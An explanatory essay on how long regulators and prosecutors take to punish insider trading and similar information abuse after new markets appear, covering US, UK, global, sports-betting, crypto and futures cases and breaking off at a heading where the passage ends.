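# How long enforcement takes to catch up with new financial incentives

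## What does it mean for enforcement to catch up, and how is the delay measured?

Traders can profit from knowing something before everyone else does. Much of that profit is legitimate, as when an analyst studies a company harder than her rivals. But some traders use information they received in a position of trust and promised not to use, and others secretly arrange the result they are betting on. When a market opens a new way to make money from prices or outcomes, some people will cheat in these ways. The enforcement lag is the time that usually passes before anyone punishes them. It has lasted decades in some markets and months in others.

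Reported delays vary partly because enforcement takes longer in some cases than in others, and partly because researchers measure the delay differently. Two researchers can study the same market and report delays that differ by ten years if one measures until legislators pass a law and the other until prosecutors bring cases regularly. A reported delay means little unless the reader knows which events mark its start and end.

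### What counts as abuse

Information abuse means profiting from confidential information in breach of a duty, or from an outcome or price that one has secretly influenced. Its best-known form is insider trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, says on its page *Insider Trading* that the offence generally consists of buying or selling a security, such as a share, based on important information that is not yet public, in breach of a relationship of trust. It also covers insiders who pass on tips, and the friends, relatives or business associates who trade on them.

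In a similar case in sports betting, Damon Jones, a former National Basketball Association player and coach, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to wire fraud conspiracy, according to the Justice Department's *Former National Basketball Association Player and Coach Damon Jones Pleads Guilty*. Between December 2022 and March 2024, he collected confidential information from teams, players and coaches and passed it to a network of bettors. The betting companies' rules barred wagers on non-public information, and the bettors falsely told the companies that they were complying.

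Prosecutors have accused another defendant in that case of fixing the result as well. The Justice Department's *Current and Former National Basketball Association Players and Four Other Individuals*, which announced an indictment in October 2025, alleges that Terry Rozier of the Charlotte Hornets told a friend he would leave a game early on March 23, 2023 because of a purported injury. The friend and other bettors put more than $200,000 on Rozier to underperform, and he left after nine minutes. The charges remain allegations, and Rozier has asked for a separate trial, according to Law360's *NBA Bettor Pleads Out, Rozier And Pal Seek Separate Trials*.

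In crypto markets, the valuable inside information is often a token listing, an exchange's announcement that its customers will be able to trade a particular crypto asset. The asset's price typically jumps on the news. Ishan Wahi, a product manager at the exchange Coinbase, knew the listing dates in advance and tipped his brother and a friend. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged In First Ever Cryptocurrency Insider Trading Tipping Scheme*, the scheme involved at least 14 announcements and at least 25 assets, and gained about $1.5 million. Wahi later pleaded guilty to two counts of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to the department's *Former Coinbase Insider Pleads Guilty In First-Ever Cryptocurrency Insider Trading Case*.

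A company director's brother-in-law, a basketball player's friend and a Coinbase manager's brother are doing much the same thing. Each learns a price-moving fact from someone who owed an employer, a team or shareholders a duty to keep it secret, then trades or bets before it is announced. Letting an associate place the trade also hides the link to the source. The NBA bettors allegedly used straw bettors, who place wagers in their own names for someone else, and the Coinbase traders allegedly used anonymous blockchain wallets.

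The duty that separates abuse from good research varies from market to market. In *Why Prediction Markets and Securities Markets Require Different Regulatory Priorities*, Macey and Enriques (2026) argue that the case for strict insider trading rules in securities markets does not automatically apply to prediction markets, where people trade event contracts that pay out depending on whether a stated event happens. If they are right, a trade that is abuse in one market may be acceptable in another, where no enforcement delay should be counted.

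### Five dated events

A market can pass through five events, each of which has a date, at least in principle:

1. **First profitable abuse.** Somebody makes money from information abuse in the market.
2. **Public recognition.** Journalists, academics, legislators or other outsiders describe the abuse openly.
3. **A rule that covers it.** A statute, regulation or venue rule makes the conduct punishable, whether or not its drafters had this market in mind. (A venue is the exchange, bookmaker or platform that takes the trade or bet.)
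4. **First case.** An enforcer brings the first formal charge or sanction for this kind of abuse in this market.
5. **Working enforcement.** Enforcers bring repeated cases, abusers face a real chance of detection, and somebody has measured an effect on conduct.

Researchers use different endpoints to measure the delay. In *Closing the “RegLag” Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, John Bagby and Nizan Packin use "RegLag" for the delay between the start of an activity and the announcement or adoption of a regulatory response, which corresponds to the third event. They trace the delay to political resistance, missing legal authority, rivalry between agencies, lack of expertise, and confusion over which agency should act and how.

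*When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009) instead uses the fourth event, the first prosecution. For each of 55 countries, it lists the year of the first insider trading law and the year of the first prosecution under it. Britain took one year to get from law to prosecution (1980 to 1981) and Sweden took nineteen (1971 to 1990). Mexico passed its law in 1975 and had prosecuted nobody by the end of 1998. These figures measure only the time from the third event, the law, to the fourth, so they don't show how long insiders had been trading before the law passed.

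Even the date of a rule can be unclear. Bhattacharya and Daouk date the American law to 1934, but the rule that US enforcement relies on is a general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities, and it does not contain the phrase "insider trading". Pakistan's guidelines explicitly banned insider trading, but nobody had enforced them by the end of 1998.

The best reason to distinguish these events is that markets react to them differently. *The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had insider trading laws, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. The cost of equity, meaning the return that shareholders demand for holding a country's shares, did not change when a country passed a law but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

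In the 2009 paper, the cost of equity in emerging markets rose when a country passed an insider trading law and left it unenforced. The proposed explanation is that law-abiding insiders stop trading while the rest carry on. With fewer competitors, the remaining insiders earn more from each secret, so they find it worth paying for better secrets, and ordinary investors lose more to them. The effect did not show up in developed countries, and the evidence for the explanation is indirect because nobody observed the insiders themselves. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat the passage of a law as the moment when enforcement caught up.

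A first prosecution is also an imperfect marker, as Bhattacharya and Daouk acknowledge. Their measure leaves out later cases, fines, suspensions and private settlements. A threat that everyone believes may also deter the abuse and leave nothing to prosecute. Budgets and staff numbers are no more reliable, since a large agency may exist for show. Bhattacharya and Daouk do assume that a law loses credibility while it goes unenforced. They score a law with no prosecution at e<sup>−t</sup> of full enforcement in its t-th year, or about 37 percent in the first year and 5 percent in the third. The first prosecution raises the score to 100 percent permanently. A single case is weak evidence of lasting enforcement, which is why working enforcement is the stricter test.

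### The arithmetic

Call the dates of the five events t₁ to t₅. The enforcement lag to any chosen end event is that event's date minus t₁. The lag to the first case, for example, is t₄ − t₁. The lag to working enforcement splits into four stages that add up to the whole:

t₅ − t₁ = (t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂) + (t₄ − t₃) + (t₅ − t₄)

Splitting the delay into the time taken to notice an abuse and the time taken to act on it shows which stage was slow. An abuse may go unnoticed for years and then prompt quick action, or people may notice it at once and spend years arguing about a rule.

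A legal hook is an existing rule that covers the new conduct. Wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications to carry out a fraud, applies in any market, so prosecutors needed no new statute to charge Wahi. Subtracting the date of public recognition from the date of the statute would give the rule stage a negative length, because the statute came before anyone noticed the abuse. The sensible convention is to count the hook from the date of public recognition, so that the rule stage has a length of zero and the stages still add up.

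The Coinbase case went through the same stages in less time. The tips began by June 2021. On April 12, 2022, a well-known Twitter account pointed out a wallet that had bought hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens about a day before Coinbase named them. Prosecutors announced the charges on July 21, 2022. Outsiders took about ten months to notice the trading, the rule stage took no time, and the charges came 100 days after the tweet.

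Regulators save a good deal of time when an existing law already covers the conduct. *Innovation Inundation*, an essay in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, estimates that a US regulator needs eighteen to twenty-four months, and sometimes longer, to draft a rule, take public comments and adopt a final version. The essay also objects to the idea of a lag, which suggests that the law follows a little behind the market, whereas some promoters deliberately grow fast to become too big to stop before a rule arrives. Non-fungible tokens, digital certificates of ownership, boomed and collapsed within a few quarters. In a market like that, regulators may never finish a rule, and the accurate entry is "no rule before the collapse" rather than a number of years. The objection is strongest for new products of uncertain legal status. The essay accepts that swift enforcement works very well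 against plain fraud.

Some delay is reasonable. The law professor Robertson (2023) points out that regulators know very little about a new financial product at first, so it makes sense to let the market develop a bit. But if they wait too long, the product's supporters become a constituency that can block even beneficial regulation.

Case lag is the time from a person's misconduct to the public charge against them. Wahi's was about thirteen months. The market's enforcement lag to the first case was almost certainly longer, since exchanges had been listing tokens for years before he sent his first known tip. Case lag depends on which act it is measured from. Prosecutors say Jones passed on medical information about Los Angeles Lakers players before games in February 2023 and January 2024. His case lag to the October 2025 indictment is about 32 months from the earlier game and 21 from the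 later one.

### One history, three delays

In an invented example, the Lantern Exchange opens in June 2000 and offers event contracts on the opening-weekend takings of films. In June 2001 a clerk at a film distributor profits by trading on unpublished sales figures. In June 2002 a newspaper reports that distributors' staff keep winning on Lantern. A general fraud statute from 1990 covers the conduct, but prosecutors do not act until June 2007, when they charge an accountant at another distributor over contracts he bought in June 2005. More cases follow, and Lantern begins to check its customers against staff lists. In June 2012 a study finds that prices no longer move suspiciously before the official figures come out.

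| Event that stops the clock | Date | Time since previous event | Enforcement lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public recognition | June 2002 | 1 year | 1 year |
| A rule that covers it | 1990 statute, counted from June 2002 | 0 years | 1 year |
| First case | June 2007 | 5 years | 6 years |
| Working enforcement | June 2012 | 5 years | 11 years |

Depending on the measure, Lantern's enforcement delay is one year or eleven, so both supporters and critics of its overseers can cite an accurate figure. The accountant's case lag is two years. The clerk has no case lag because nobody ever charges him.

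### The missing first date

We know about the clerk in Lantern's history, but in a real market we might never learn about such a person, because undetected abuse leaves no court file and often no trace. Without the newspaper report, a historian of Lantern would mistake the accountant's 2005 trades for the first abuse and report a lag of two years to the first case, when the true lag is six.

The mistake is hard to avoid, because the first known abuse is usually the first one somebody caught. It nearly always makes enforcement look faster than it was. For example, prosecutors dated the Coinbase tips from "at least in June 2021", so the tips may have begun earlier. Crypto is a partial exception, since a public blockchain keeps old transactions that anyone can search for suspicious activity. That is how an outsider spotted the wallet in April 2022.

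A range represents the delay better than a single figure. Counting from the earliest proven abuse gives the shortest possible lag, and counting from the market's opening date gives the longest. For Lantern's first case, the range is two to seven years. The upper end can also mislead if the venue was at first too small to have anything worth stealing. Unknown starting dates also make it harder to forecast from past delays.

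### Who enforces

Public regulators and prosecutors do the most visible enforcement work. The SEC is the primary enforcer of US securities law, according to Justia's *Regulatory Compliance and Enforcement of Securities Laws and Rules*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and the exchanges that list event contracts, and Justice Department prosecutors bring criminal charges. Civil and criminal cases can proceed at the same time. For example, the SEC opened civil proceedings against Wahi and his associates on the day that prosecutors announced their charges.

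Exchanges police their own members. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, American stock exchanges began as member-owned bodies and developed private controls out of necessity, then a 1934 law made them partners of the federal regulators. John Dickinson, an assistant secretary of commerce, warned that they might not regulate themselves as diligently as the government wished. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025) describes these self-regulatory organisations as both private nonprofits and deputies of the government. The CFTC relies on the same arrangement in prediction markets. After the exchange Kalshi flagged cases of its own, PYMNTS's *CFTC Vows Clean Prediction Markets as Kalshi Flags Insider Trading* reported that the CFTC's head, Michael Selig, had called exchanges the first line of defence against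 insider trading.

Sports leagues can act without a court. The NBA banned Toronto Raptors player Jontay Porter for life in 2024, the same year he left two games early by arrangement with bettors. Front Office Sports' *NBA Betting Scandal Far Beyond Terry Rozier and Damon Jones* traced the ban to the investigation that led to the October 2025 indictment. A record of enforcement therefore has to specify whether only a charge brought by the state counts as a first case, or whether a league ban or an exchange's fine does too.

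The last group, private plaintiffs, can sue under some securities laws, but a victim of insider trading rarely knows who was on the other side of the trade. Polinsky and Shavell, whose work Bhattacharya and Daouk review, conclude that public enforcement works best when victims do not know who harmed them. In their study of securities laws generally, La Porta and colleagues find that private enforcement and compulsory disclosure help markets, while public enforcement does little. The two findings are compatible if private suits work mainly against fraud in the sale of new securities, where the buyer knows whom to sue. Victims of information abuse usually do not know whom to sue, so they depend on regulators, prosecutors and trading venues.

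## How long did securities markets take to police insider trading?

The United States was the first country to punish insider trading, but it took decades to do so regularly. Congress passed the statute behind American enforcement in 1934, the SEC brought its first case over trading on a stock exchange in 1961, and heavy penalties became common only in the late 1980s. Most other countries started later. Of the 38 countries that had prosecuted insider trading by the end of 1998, 29 brought their first case in the 1990s.

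### Lawful trading before 1934

In the early twentieth century, an American company director who bought shares on an exchange before good news came out usually broke no law. The best-known example is Goodwin v. Agassiz, decided by the highest court of Massachusetts in 1933. Two directors of the Cliff Mining Company knew of a geologist's theory that there might be copper in the area, and in 1926 they bought the company's shares on the Boston Stock Exchange without disclosing the theory. Goodwin, a shareholder who had sold his shares, sued and lost. The court reasoned that directors owe their duties to the company rather than to each shareholder, and that a director trading on an exchange could not be expected to find the unknown person on the other side of the trade and tell him everything.

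Courts were stricter when the two sides dealt with each other directly. In Strong v. Repide (1909), the US Supreme Court ruled against a director who had used an agent to buy a shareholder's stock. The director had hidden that he was negotiating a sale of the company's land that would make the stock far more valuable.

These cases make it hard to say when the American enforcement lag began. Information abuse requires a breach of duty, and the courts recognised no duty to the sellers on an exchange. Strictly speaking, the Cliff Mining directors therefore committed no abuse, although they did what American enforcers now punish.

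### From a fraud rule to a ban

Congress worried about insider trading when it wrote the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, but the act did not ban it. Gevurtz (2002), in *The Globalization of Insider Trading Prohibitions*, calls it misleading to trace the ban to that year. The act made directors, officers and owners of more than 10 percent of a company's shares hand over any profit from buying and selling those shares within six months. A director who bought on secret information in January had to give up his profit if he sold in May, but could keep it if he waited until August. The rule did not apply to anyone outside those groups.

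A broader clause, section 10(b), outlawed deceptive devices in buying or selling securities when they broke rules that the SEC would write. The SEC wrote the most important of these rules, Rule 10b-5, in 1942, after its staff heard that a company president in Boston was buying out his own shareholders. He had told them that business was bad when he knew that earnings were about to quadruple. Pitt and Hardison (1992), in *Games Without Frontiers*, date the rule to 1943 and say the complaint was about an insider who bought without disclosing good news, but the president had also lied. Gevurtz calls the later ban on insider trading an "almost accidental byproduct" of a rule aimed at very different conduct.

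The SEC first applied the rule to trading on an exchange without disclosing inside information in 1961, in a case against the brokerage Cady, Roberts & Co. In November 1959 the board of the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright voted to cut its dividend. One of the directors also worked for the brokerage, and he told a partner there, Robert Gintel, who sold shares before the news became public. The SEC reasoned that it is unfair for people with access to information meant only for a corporate purpose to use it against traders who lack it, so they must either disclose the information or abstain from trading. The SEC suspended Gintel from the New York Stock Exchange for 20 days.

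A federal appeals court adopted the same reasoning in SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur in 1968. The company had found a rich copper and zinc deposit in Ontario in November 1963 and kept it quiet until April 1964, while officers and employees bought its shares and options on them. The insiders in Goodwin v. Agassiz had also bought mining shares on an exchange while keeping quiet about copper, and they won, but the Texas Gulf insiders lost. It was the first time a federal court had held that insider trading violated federal securities law.

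The first criminal case, against Vincent Chiarella, failed. He worked for a New York printer that produced documents for takeover bids. The bidders left out the names of the companies they planned to buy, but he worked them out from other details, bought shares and made about $30,000. A jury convicted him in 1978. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in March 1980, almost 46 years after Congress passed the act. The majority reasoned that silence is fraud only when the silent person has a duty to speak, and that Chiarella had no such duty to the shareholders who sold to him because he was a stranger who dealt with them through an anonymous market.

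### The classical and misappropriation theories

After Chiarella, American enforcers had to identify a duty in every case. Lawyers now do this with two theories, which differ over whom the trader deceived.

Under the classical theory, the trader deceives the shareholders of the company whose stock he trades. A chief executive who buys shares before announcing record profits has a duty to those shareholders, so his silence defrauds the ones who sell to him. The theory also covers outsiders who temporarily take on the same duty, such as the company's lawyers and accountants.

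The misappropriation theory covers traders like Chiarella, who have no tie to the company whose shares they buy but deceive the source of their information, typically an employer or client who trusted them with it. Chief Justice Warren Burger took this view in his Chiarella dissent, writing that the printer "stole" the information. The majority declined to rule on the theory because prosecutors had not put it to the jury.

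In Dirks v. SEC (1983), the Supreme Court limited the liability of people who receive tips. Raymond Dirks, a securities analyst, learned from a former officer of an insurance company that it was fabricating its business. He investigated, and clients he told about the fraud sold their shares. The SEC censured him, but the Court sided with him. It held that a person who receives a tip breaks the law only if the tipper breached a duty for personal benefit, and Dirks's source had wanted to expose the fraud. In Salman v. United States (2016), the Court held that a gift of information to a relative who trades on it can count as such a benefit.

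The misappropriation theory remained unsettled for 17 years after Chiarella. In 1987 the Supreme Court split evenly on it in the case of R. Foster Winans, a Wall Street Journal columnist who had leaked his columns to a stockbroker before publication. But all the justices upheld his convictions for mail and wire fraud, because he had taken confidential information that belonged to his employer. That ruling gave prosecutors a way to pursue such cases without relying on securities law. The Court accepted the theory in 1997, in the case of James O'Hagan, a lawyer who had bought securities of the food company Pillsbury while his firm represented a company planning to bid for it.

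Other countries avoided much of this argument by writing a specific offence into law. Gevurtz contrasts the American approach with Australia's, where the ban applies to anyone who holds inside information, however they got it.

### When American enforcement began to work

The United States was far from enforcing insider trading rules effectively in 1961, when its leading case ended in a 20-day suspension. For years afterwards, the worst a trader usually faced in a civil case was having to give back the profit, so insider trading remained an attractive bet.

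In 1984 Congress let the SEC seek penalties of up to three times the profit gained or loss avoided. In 1988 it doubled the maximum prison term to ten years, exposed firms to penalties for failing to supervise their staff, and authorised rewards for informants.

The cases that made insider trading notorious came between those two laws. An anonymous letter to the brokerage Merrill Lynch in 1985 set off an inquiry that led to Dennis Levine, an investment banker who traded through a bank in the Bahamas. He cooperated and implicated Ivan Boesky, a famous speculator in takeover stocks, who then implicated others. Levine had reportedly amassed $12.6 million and Boesky agreed to repay $50 million, according to the London Review of Books. Boesky also paid a $50 million penalty. Compliance Week, a trade publication, dates aggressive American enforcement to the late 1980s and to these two cases.

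Some evidence suggests that enforcement changed behaviour. In *Becker Meets Kyle*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta studied insiders whom the SEC had prosecuted. When penalties or the likelihood of prosecution rose, these insiders traded less aggressively and on fewer, more valuable secrets. The sample includes only people who traded and got caught, so it can't show how many others stopped insider trading altogether.

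The most defensible date for working enforcement is therefore about 1988. A stricter judge could wait until 1997, when the Supreme Court settled the misappropriation theory, but by then prosecutors had been winning major cases for a decade. The starting date matters even more:

| Starting event | Years to the SEC's first exchange case (1961) | Years to working enforcement (about 1988) |
|---|---|---|
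| Cliff Mining purchases, 1926 | 35 | 62 |
| Securities Exchange Act, 1934 | 27 | 54 |
| Rule 10b-5, 1942 | 19 | 46 |
| Cady, Roberts decision, 1961 | 0 | 27 |

The last row applies if the SEC created the ban in 1961. On that view, the same decision created the rule and was the first case to enforce it, so there was no delay between the two.

### How the ban spread

Few other governments saw insider trading as a problem. Pitt and Hardison cite one account that French people's relatives and friends expected inside tips as a social duty, and another that Japanese brokers treated advance news of companies as part of their service. As late as 1986, only three of the twelve members of the European Economic Community banned insider trading. People knew that insiders traded, but they were slow to agree that it was wrong.

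One clause of Japan's securities law followed the wording of Rule 10b-5, which had supported a ban on insider trading in the United States, but Gevurtz reports that the Japanese authorities refused to read the clause as covering insider trading. In 1987 a bank sold its shares in Tateho Chemical Industries a day before the company announced massive losses. The incident caused an outcry, and Japan created an explicit offence the following year. A law that could cover insider trading therefore shortens the delay only where officials are willing to use it that way.

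Foreign pressure hastened other laws. The SEC often needed evidence from Swiss banks, but under a treaty Switzerland helped only when the conduct was a crime in both countries. The United States strongly encouraged Switzerland to make insider trading a crime, which it did in 1988. A 1989 European Community directive required every member to ban insider trading by June 1992. Germany, which had relied on voluntary codes, acted late and despite strong domestic opposition. Governments also hoped that a ban would attract investors and make it cheaper for local companies to raise money.

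The best-known record of insider trading laws is the survey that Bhattacharya and Daouk published in 2002. They asked stock exchanges whether their country had such a law, when it had passed it, and whether and when anyone had first been prosecuted under it, successfully or not. Before 1990, 34 countries had laws and nine had prosecuted someone. By the end of the survey, those numbers had risen to 87 and 38.

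Bhattacharya and Daouk also used the survey to test whether enforcement mattered to investors. They adjusted each country's share returns for risk and looked for changes after the law and after the first prosecution. The cost of equity fell only after the first prosecution, even when they controlled for other influences, including exchange-rate risk, the opening of markets to foreign investors and how easily shares could be traded. But a country might start prosecuting because its market is already changing, which would make enforcement look more powerful than it is. When Bhattacharya and Daouk returned to the data in 2009, they found that the timing of laws and prosecutions did depend on such influences, so the size of the 2002 effect is less certain than its direction.

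Levine, Lin and Wei (2017), in *Insider Trading and Innovation*, found a similar pattern in patents. They studied 74 countries that had passed laws since 1976, of which 29 had enforced them before 2002. After a country's first enforcement, its industries produced about 15 percent more patents on average, and citations to its patents rose by 29 percent. Passing a law had no such effect. They propose that outsiders work harder to value complicated companies once they stop losing to insiders, which makes it easier for inventive companies to raise money. Patents showed no upward trend before the first case, and the gains were larger in industries that are naturally innovative or hard for outsiders to value. A general economic boom is therefore a less likely explanation, but other reforms that arrived in the same year and helped the same industries could still have contributed to the gains.

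Fernandes and Ferreira (2009), in *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness*, list the year of the first prosecution for 48 countries, using Bhattacharya and Daouk's dates. Nine fall before 1990 and nine more in 1996 alone:

| Period | First prosecutions | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1979 | 5 | United States (1961), France (1975), Canada (1976), Brazil and Singapore (1978) |
| 1980–1989 | 4 | United Kingdom (1981), South Korea (1988), Israel and Taiwan (1989) |
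| 1990–1994 | 11 | Japan, Norway and Sweden (1990); Czech Republic, Finland, Poland and Thailand (1993); Belgium, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Peru (1994) |
| 1995–1998 | 15 | Argentina, Germany, Hungary and Switzerland (1995); Australia, Chile, Denmark, Greece, Indonesia, Italy, Malaysia, Sri Lanka and Turkey (1996); India and Spain (1998) |
| None by the end of 1998 | 13 | Austria, China, Colombia, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan, the Philippines, Portugal, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela |

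Once a law existed, the wait for a first case varied widely. France took eight years (1967 to 1975), Switzerland seven (1988 to 1995) and Japan two (1988 to 1990). The table overstates how common enforcement was, since 73 percent of its countries had prosecuted someone, compared with 37 percent of the 103 countries in the full survey. Fernandes and Ferreira needed years of share price data, which larger and better-run markets are more likely to have.

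They used the dates to test whether share prices became more informative, meaning that they tracked the fortunes of individual companies rather than moving with the whole market. Prices became more informative after the first prosecution in developed countries, but there was no significant change in emerging markets. This was probably because much of the information there had been reaching prices through insiders' own trades, and there were too few analysts to replace them.

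All of these results depend on what stock exchanges told Bhattacharya and Daouk, and at least one date looks wrong. They record Australia's first prosecution as 1996, but Pitt and Hardison (1992) describe the arrest of three employees of an investment bank in Melbourne on insider trading charges. Newspapers were discussing the arrests by March 1989. A jury acquitted one defendant in 1991, and the authorities later dropped the remaining charges. The survey was supposed to count unsuccessful prosecutions, so the Australian date is about seven years late. Other exchanges may also have forgotten failed cases, which would make first enforcement look slower than it was.

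### Mexico's 27 years

Mexico outlawed insider trading in 1975 but formally accused nobody until 2002, according to Cruces and Kawamura (2005), in *Insider Trading and Corporate Governance in Latin America*. The American delay, from 1934 to 1961, was also 27 years, but American officials had no explicit ban to enforce during that time.

Cruces and Kawamura doubt that Mexican insiders simply obeyed the law, because earlier research by Bhattacharya and others pointed to widespread and unpunished insider trading in Mexico. That research found that Mexican share prices fully reflected company news before companies released it, as would happen if insiders had already traded on the news.

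Pitt and Hardison mention an insider trading case, filed abroad by May 1991, against a Mexican executive over the proposed takeover of an American company. Mexico then began to educate its securities professionals about Mexican and American insider trading law. The first accusation in Mexico came eleven years after that.

Cruces and Kawamura also estimated how often trades in Latin American shares came from people with private information, using more than 80 million records of trades and quotes from October 2003 to September 2004. Mexico's average was lower than the region's. But their measure includes lawful trading by well-informed analysts, and they have no comparable estimate from before 2002, so their results can't show whether the first accusation made a difference.

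### Three dates for Britain's first case

British law calls the offence insider dealing, and sources date the first case to 1981, 1987 or 2008. Each date counts something different.

In March 1980 a trade minister told Parliament that insider dealing was "not an offence at present", according to Hansard (1980), the official record of its proceedings. A new companies act made it an offence from June 23, 1980. In the first year, the London Stock Exchange referred suspicious dealings in the shares of 16 companies to the trade department, but a minister admitted that none had yet led to a prosecution (Hansard, 1981). The first conviction came on August 22, 1981, and the defendant paid no fine, according to the government's list of all convictions in Hansard (1998). Bhattacharya and Daouk also give 1981 as the year of the first prosecution by any public authority.

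Five people on the government's list were convicted before Geoffrey Collier, but *1987 Stock-broker guilty of corruption* (2026), an anniversary column in the Macau Daily Times, calls his July 1987 conviction the first. Collier, head of securities at the bank Morgan Grenfell, had traded on a secret takeover bid. His case did involve a new power. The trade department had been able to appoint inspectors to investigate insider dealing only since November 1986, according to Hansard (1989), and it appointed them in Collier's case twelve days after one of his trades. The use of this new power and the prominence of his job probably explain the column's mistake.

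The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator at the time, had the power to prosecute insider trading from 2001 but first used it in January 2008. Compliance Week reported that Britain filed its first three criminal actions that year, but they were the first only for the FSA. *An inside job?* (King and Burger, 2008) explains that the trade department and the Serious Fraud Office had brought the earlier prosecutions. In March 2009, a jury convicted the two defendants in the January 2008 case, a solicitor and his father-in-law (Mondo Visione, *Solicitor And His Father-In-Law Found Guilty*, 2009).

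British enforcement was light for the first 15 years. Between 1981 and 1996 the courts convicted 23 people, and only one received a prison sentence that was not wholly suspended. Several others were fined £2,000 or less. Prosecutors also lost often. By February 1990 the trade department had completed cases against 21 people and won convictions against 11, one of whom won on appeal (Hansard 1990). Official counts differ slightly. Hansard (1999) gives a Home Office figure of one conviction in England and Wales in 1987, while the 1998 list has two.

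Convictions came faster after the FSA's first success. In March 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that people "should be very frightened of the FSA". By the end of 2013 the FSA and its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had obtained almost two dozen convictions, according to Compliance Week, about as many in five years as the courts had reached in the first fifteen years. Britain therefore had working enforcement from 2009 at the earliest, 28 years after the first conviction. The American gap, from 1961 to about 1988, was 27 years.

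### What British share prices suggest

The British regulator publishes a market cleanliness statistic to indicate how much insider dealing goes on, which conviction counts don't show. The statistic is the share of takeover announcements that follow an abnormal rise in the target's share price. If insiders buy before the news, the price tends to climb early, so a lower figure suggests a cleaner market.

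| Year | Takeovers with an abnormal price move beforehand | Series |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 24% | Early FSA estimates |
| 2004 | 32.4% | Early FSA estimates |
| 2005 | 23.7% | Early FSA estimates |
| 2010 | Over 35% | Annual series |
| 2013 | 15.1% | Annual series |
| 2014 | 13.9% | Annual series |
| 2018 | 10% | Annual series |
| 2020 | 22% | Annual series |
| 2021 | 8% | Annual series |
| 2022 | 25% | Annual series |
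| 2024 | 37.8% | Revised method |
| 2025 | 41.1% | Revised method |

The early estimates, from Professional Adviser's *Insider trading on takeovers 'remains high'*, show no lasting improvement between 2000 and 2005, although a new financial services act that gave the FSA its powers took effect in between. The fall from 2010 to 2014 is more encouraging because it followed the first FSA convictions. The FCA said at the time that the decline suggested insider trading had become rarer, but warned that the statistic was not a perfect measure, according to IR Impact's *Suspicious trading ahead of merger announcements drops to all-time low in UK* (2015).

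Later figures make that reading less certain. The statistic more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, fell to 8 percent in 2021 and tripled the next year. Insider dealing itself is unlikely to change that fast. The sample of takeovers has shrunk over the past decade, as the FCA's *Delivering assertive action on market abuse* acknowledges, so a few bids can move the statistic.

The 41.1 percent for 2025 is not comparable with the 13.9 percent for 2014, because the FCA changed its method in November 2024 and the new one gives systematically higher figures, according to the FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26*. Within the new series, the figure rose by about three points in a year. Even under the new method, a price can climb without insider trading if analysts or journalists guessed the target correctly. The statistic covers only the two days before an announcement, so it misses insiders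 who buy earlier. It also misses those who trade too little to move the price.

The FCA therefore publishes two other measures. In 2025 it found abnormal trading volumes before 154 of 1,898 announcements that could move prices, or 8.1 percent, up from 6 percent a year earlier. The second measure covers individual traders who bought or sold shares they rarely trade, or traded unusually heavily, and profited from news that followed. By this measure, 5.5 percent of trading in sensitive periods was potentially anomalous, though those periods covered only 0.5 percent of all trading. Both measures rose in 2025, when markets were also volatile. Sentences have become much heavier. The FCA reported in July 2026 that two insider dealing cases had led to a combined 11 years in prison in a single year.

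## Why did futures markets wait until 2010 for rules on insider trading and spoofing?

Before 2010, American futures law deliberately allowed most trading on private information. It never deliberately allowed spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. But the main rule against spoofing was a ban on price manipulation that regulators could hardly ever enforce in contested cases. In July 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which changed the rules on both practices. The new rules took effect in the summer of 2011. Regulators brought the first spoofing case under them in 2013 and the first insider trading case in 2015.

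### Why merchants could trade on secrets

A futures contract sets a price today for something to be delivered later, such as wheat or crude oil. Suppose an exporter has promised a buyer a large amount of wheat at a fixed price but has not yet bought the grain. If the price of wheat rises in the meantime, the exporter loses money. It can protect itself by buying wheat futures, which gain value when wheat prices rise. This is called hedging, and it is one of the main reasons futures markets exist.

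The exporter also knows about a big sale that nobody else knows about, and the news will probably push prices up. A company insider with news like that must disclose it or abstain from trading the company's shares. If the exporter had to disclose its sale, the price would rise before it could buy its futures. If it had to abstain, it could not hedge at all. Dinehart (1985), an economist at the CFTC, the futures regulator, wrote in *Insider Trading and the Agricultural Futures Market* that "all hedging is insider trading by definition".

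Futures traders also seldom owe each other the duty on which American insider trading law rests. Nor does any single company control most of the important information about wheat, as it would about its own shares. Dinehart took both points from a 1984 study by Philip Johnson, a former chairman of the CFTC.

The last argument is that futures prices are more useful to the farmers and millers who plan with them if those prices reflect what the best-informed merchants know. Another 1984 study, by Fischel and Grossman, added that the chance to profit from information gives traders a reason to look for it.

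Large grain sales to the Soviet Union in the 1970s and events in the cattle market in 1980 raised suspicions that insiders were profiting at other traders' expense. GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted concerns that some grain futures traders gained an advantage from important nonpublic information. Neil Smith, a congressman from Iowa, pressed the issue, and in 1982 Congress ordered the CFTC to study it.

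In 1984, the CFTC reported that it had found little evidence of insider trading, and it did not recommend a ban. It estimated that speculators with possible access to inside information held only 3.7 percent of the grain contracts that gain when prices rise and 1.3 percent of those that gain when prices fall. In its survey of large companies, 76 percent of the 81 grain and soybean companies that replied had policies restricting or prohibiting employees' futures trading, compared with 33 percent of the 84 livestock companies.

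That evidence was weak. A company's policy doesn't show what its traders did, and a trader can profit from a secret without holding a large share of the market. Regulators were also unlikely to find many cases of something that was mostly legal. Still, the survey showed that many grain companies saw a risk in their own employees' trading, and the CFTC's first insider trading case, three decades later, concerned such trading.

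### The exceptions

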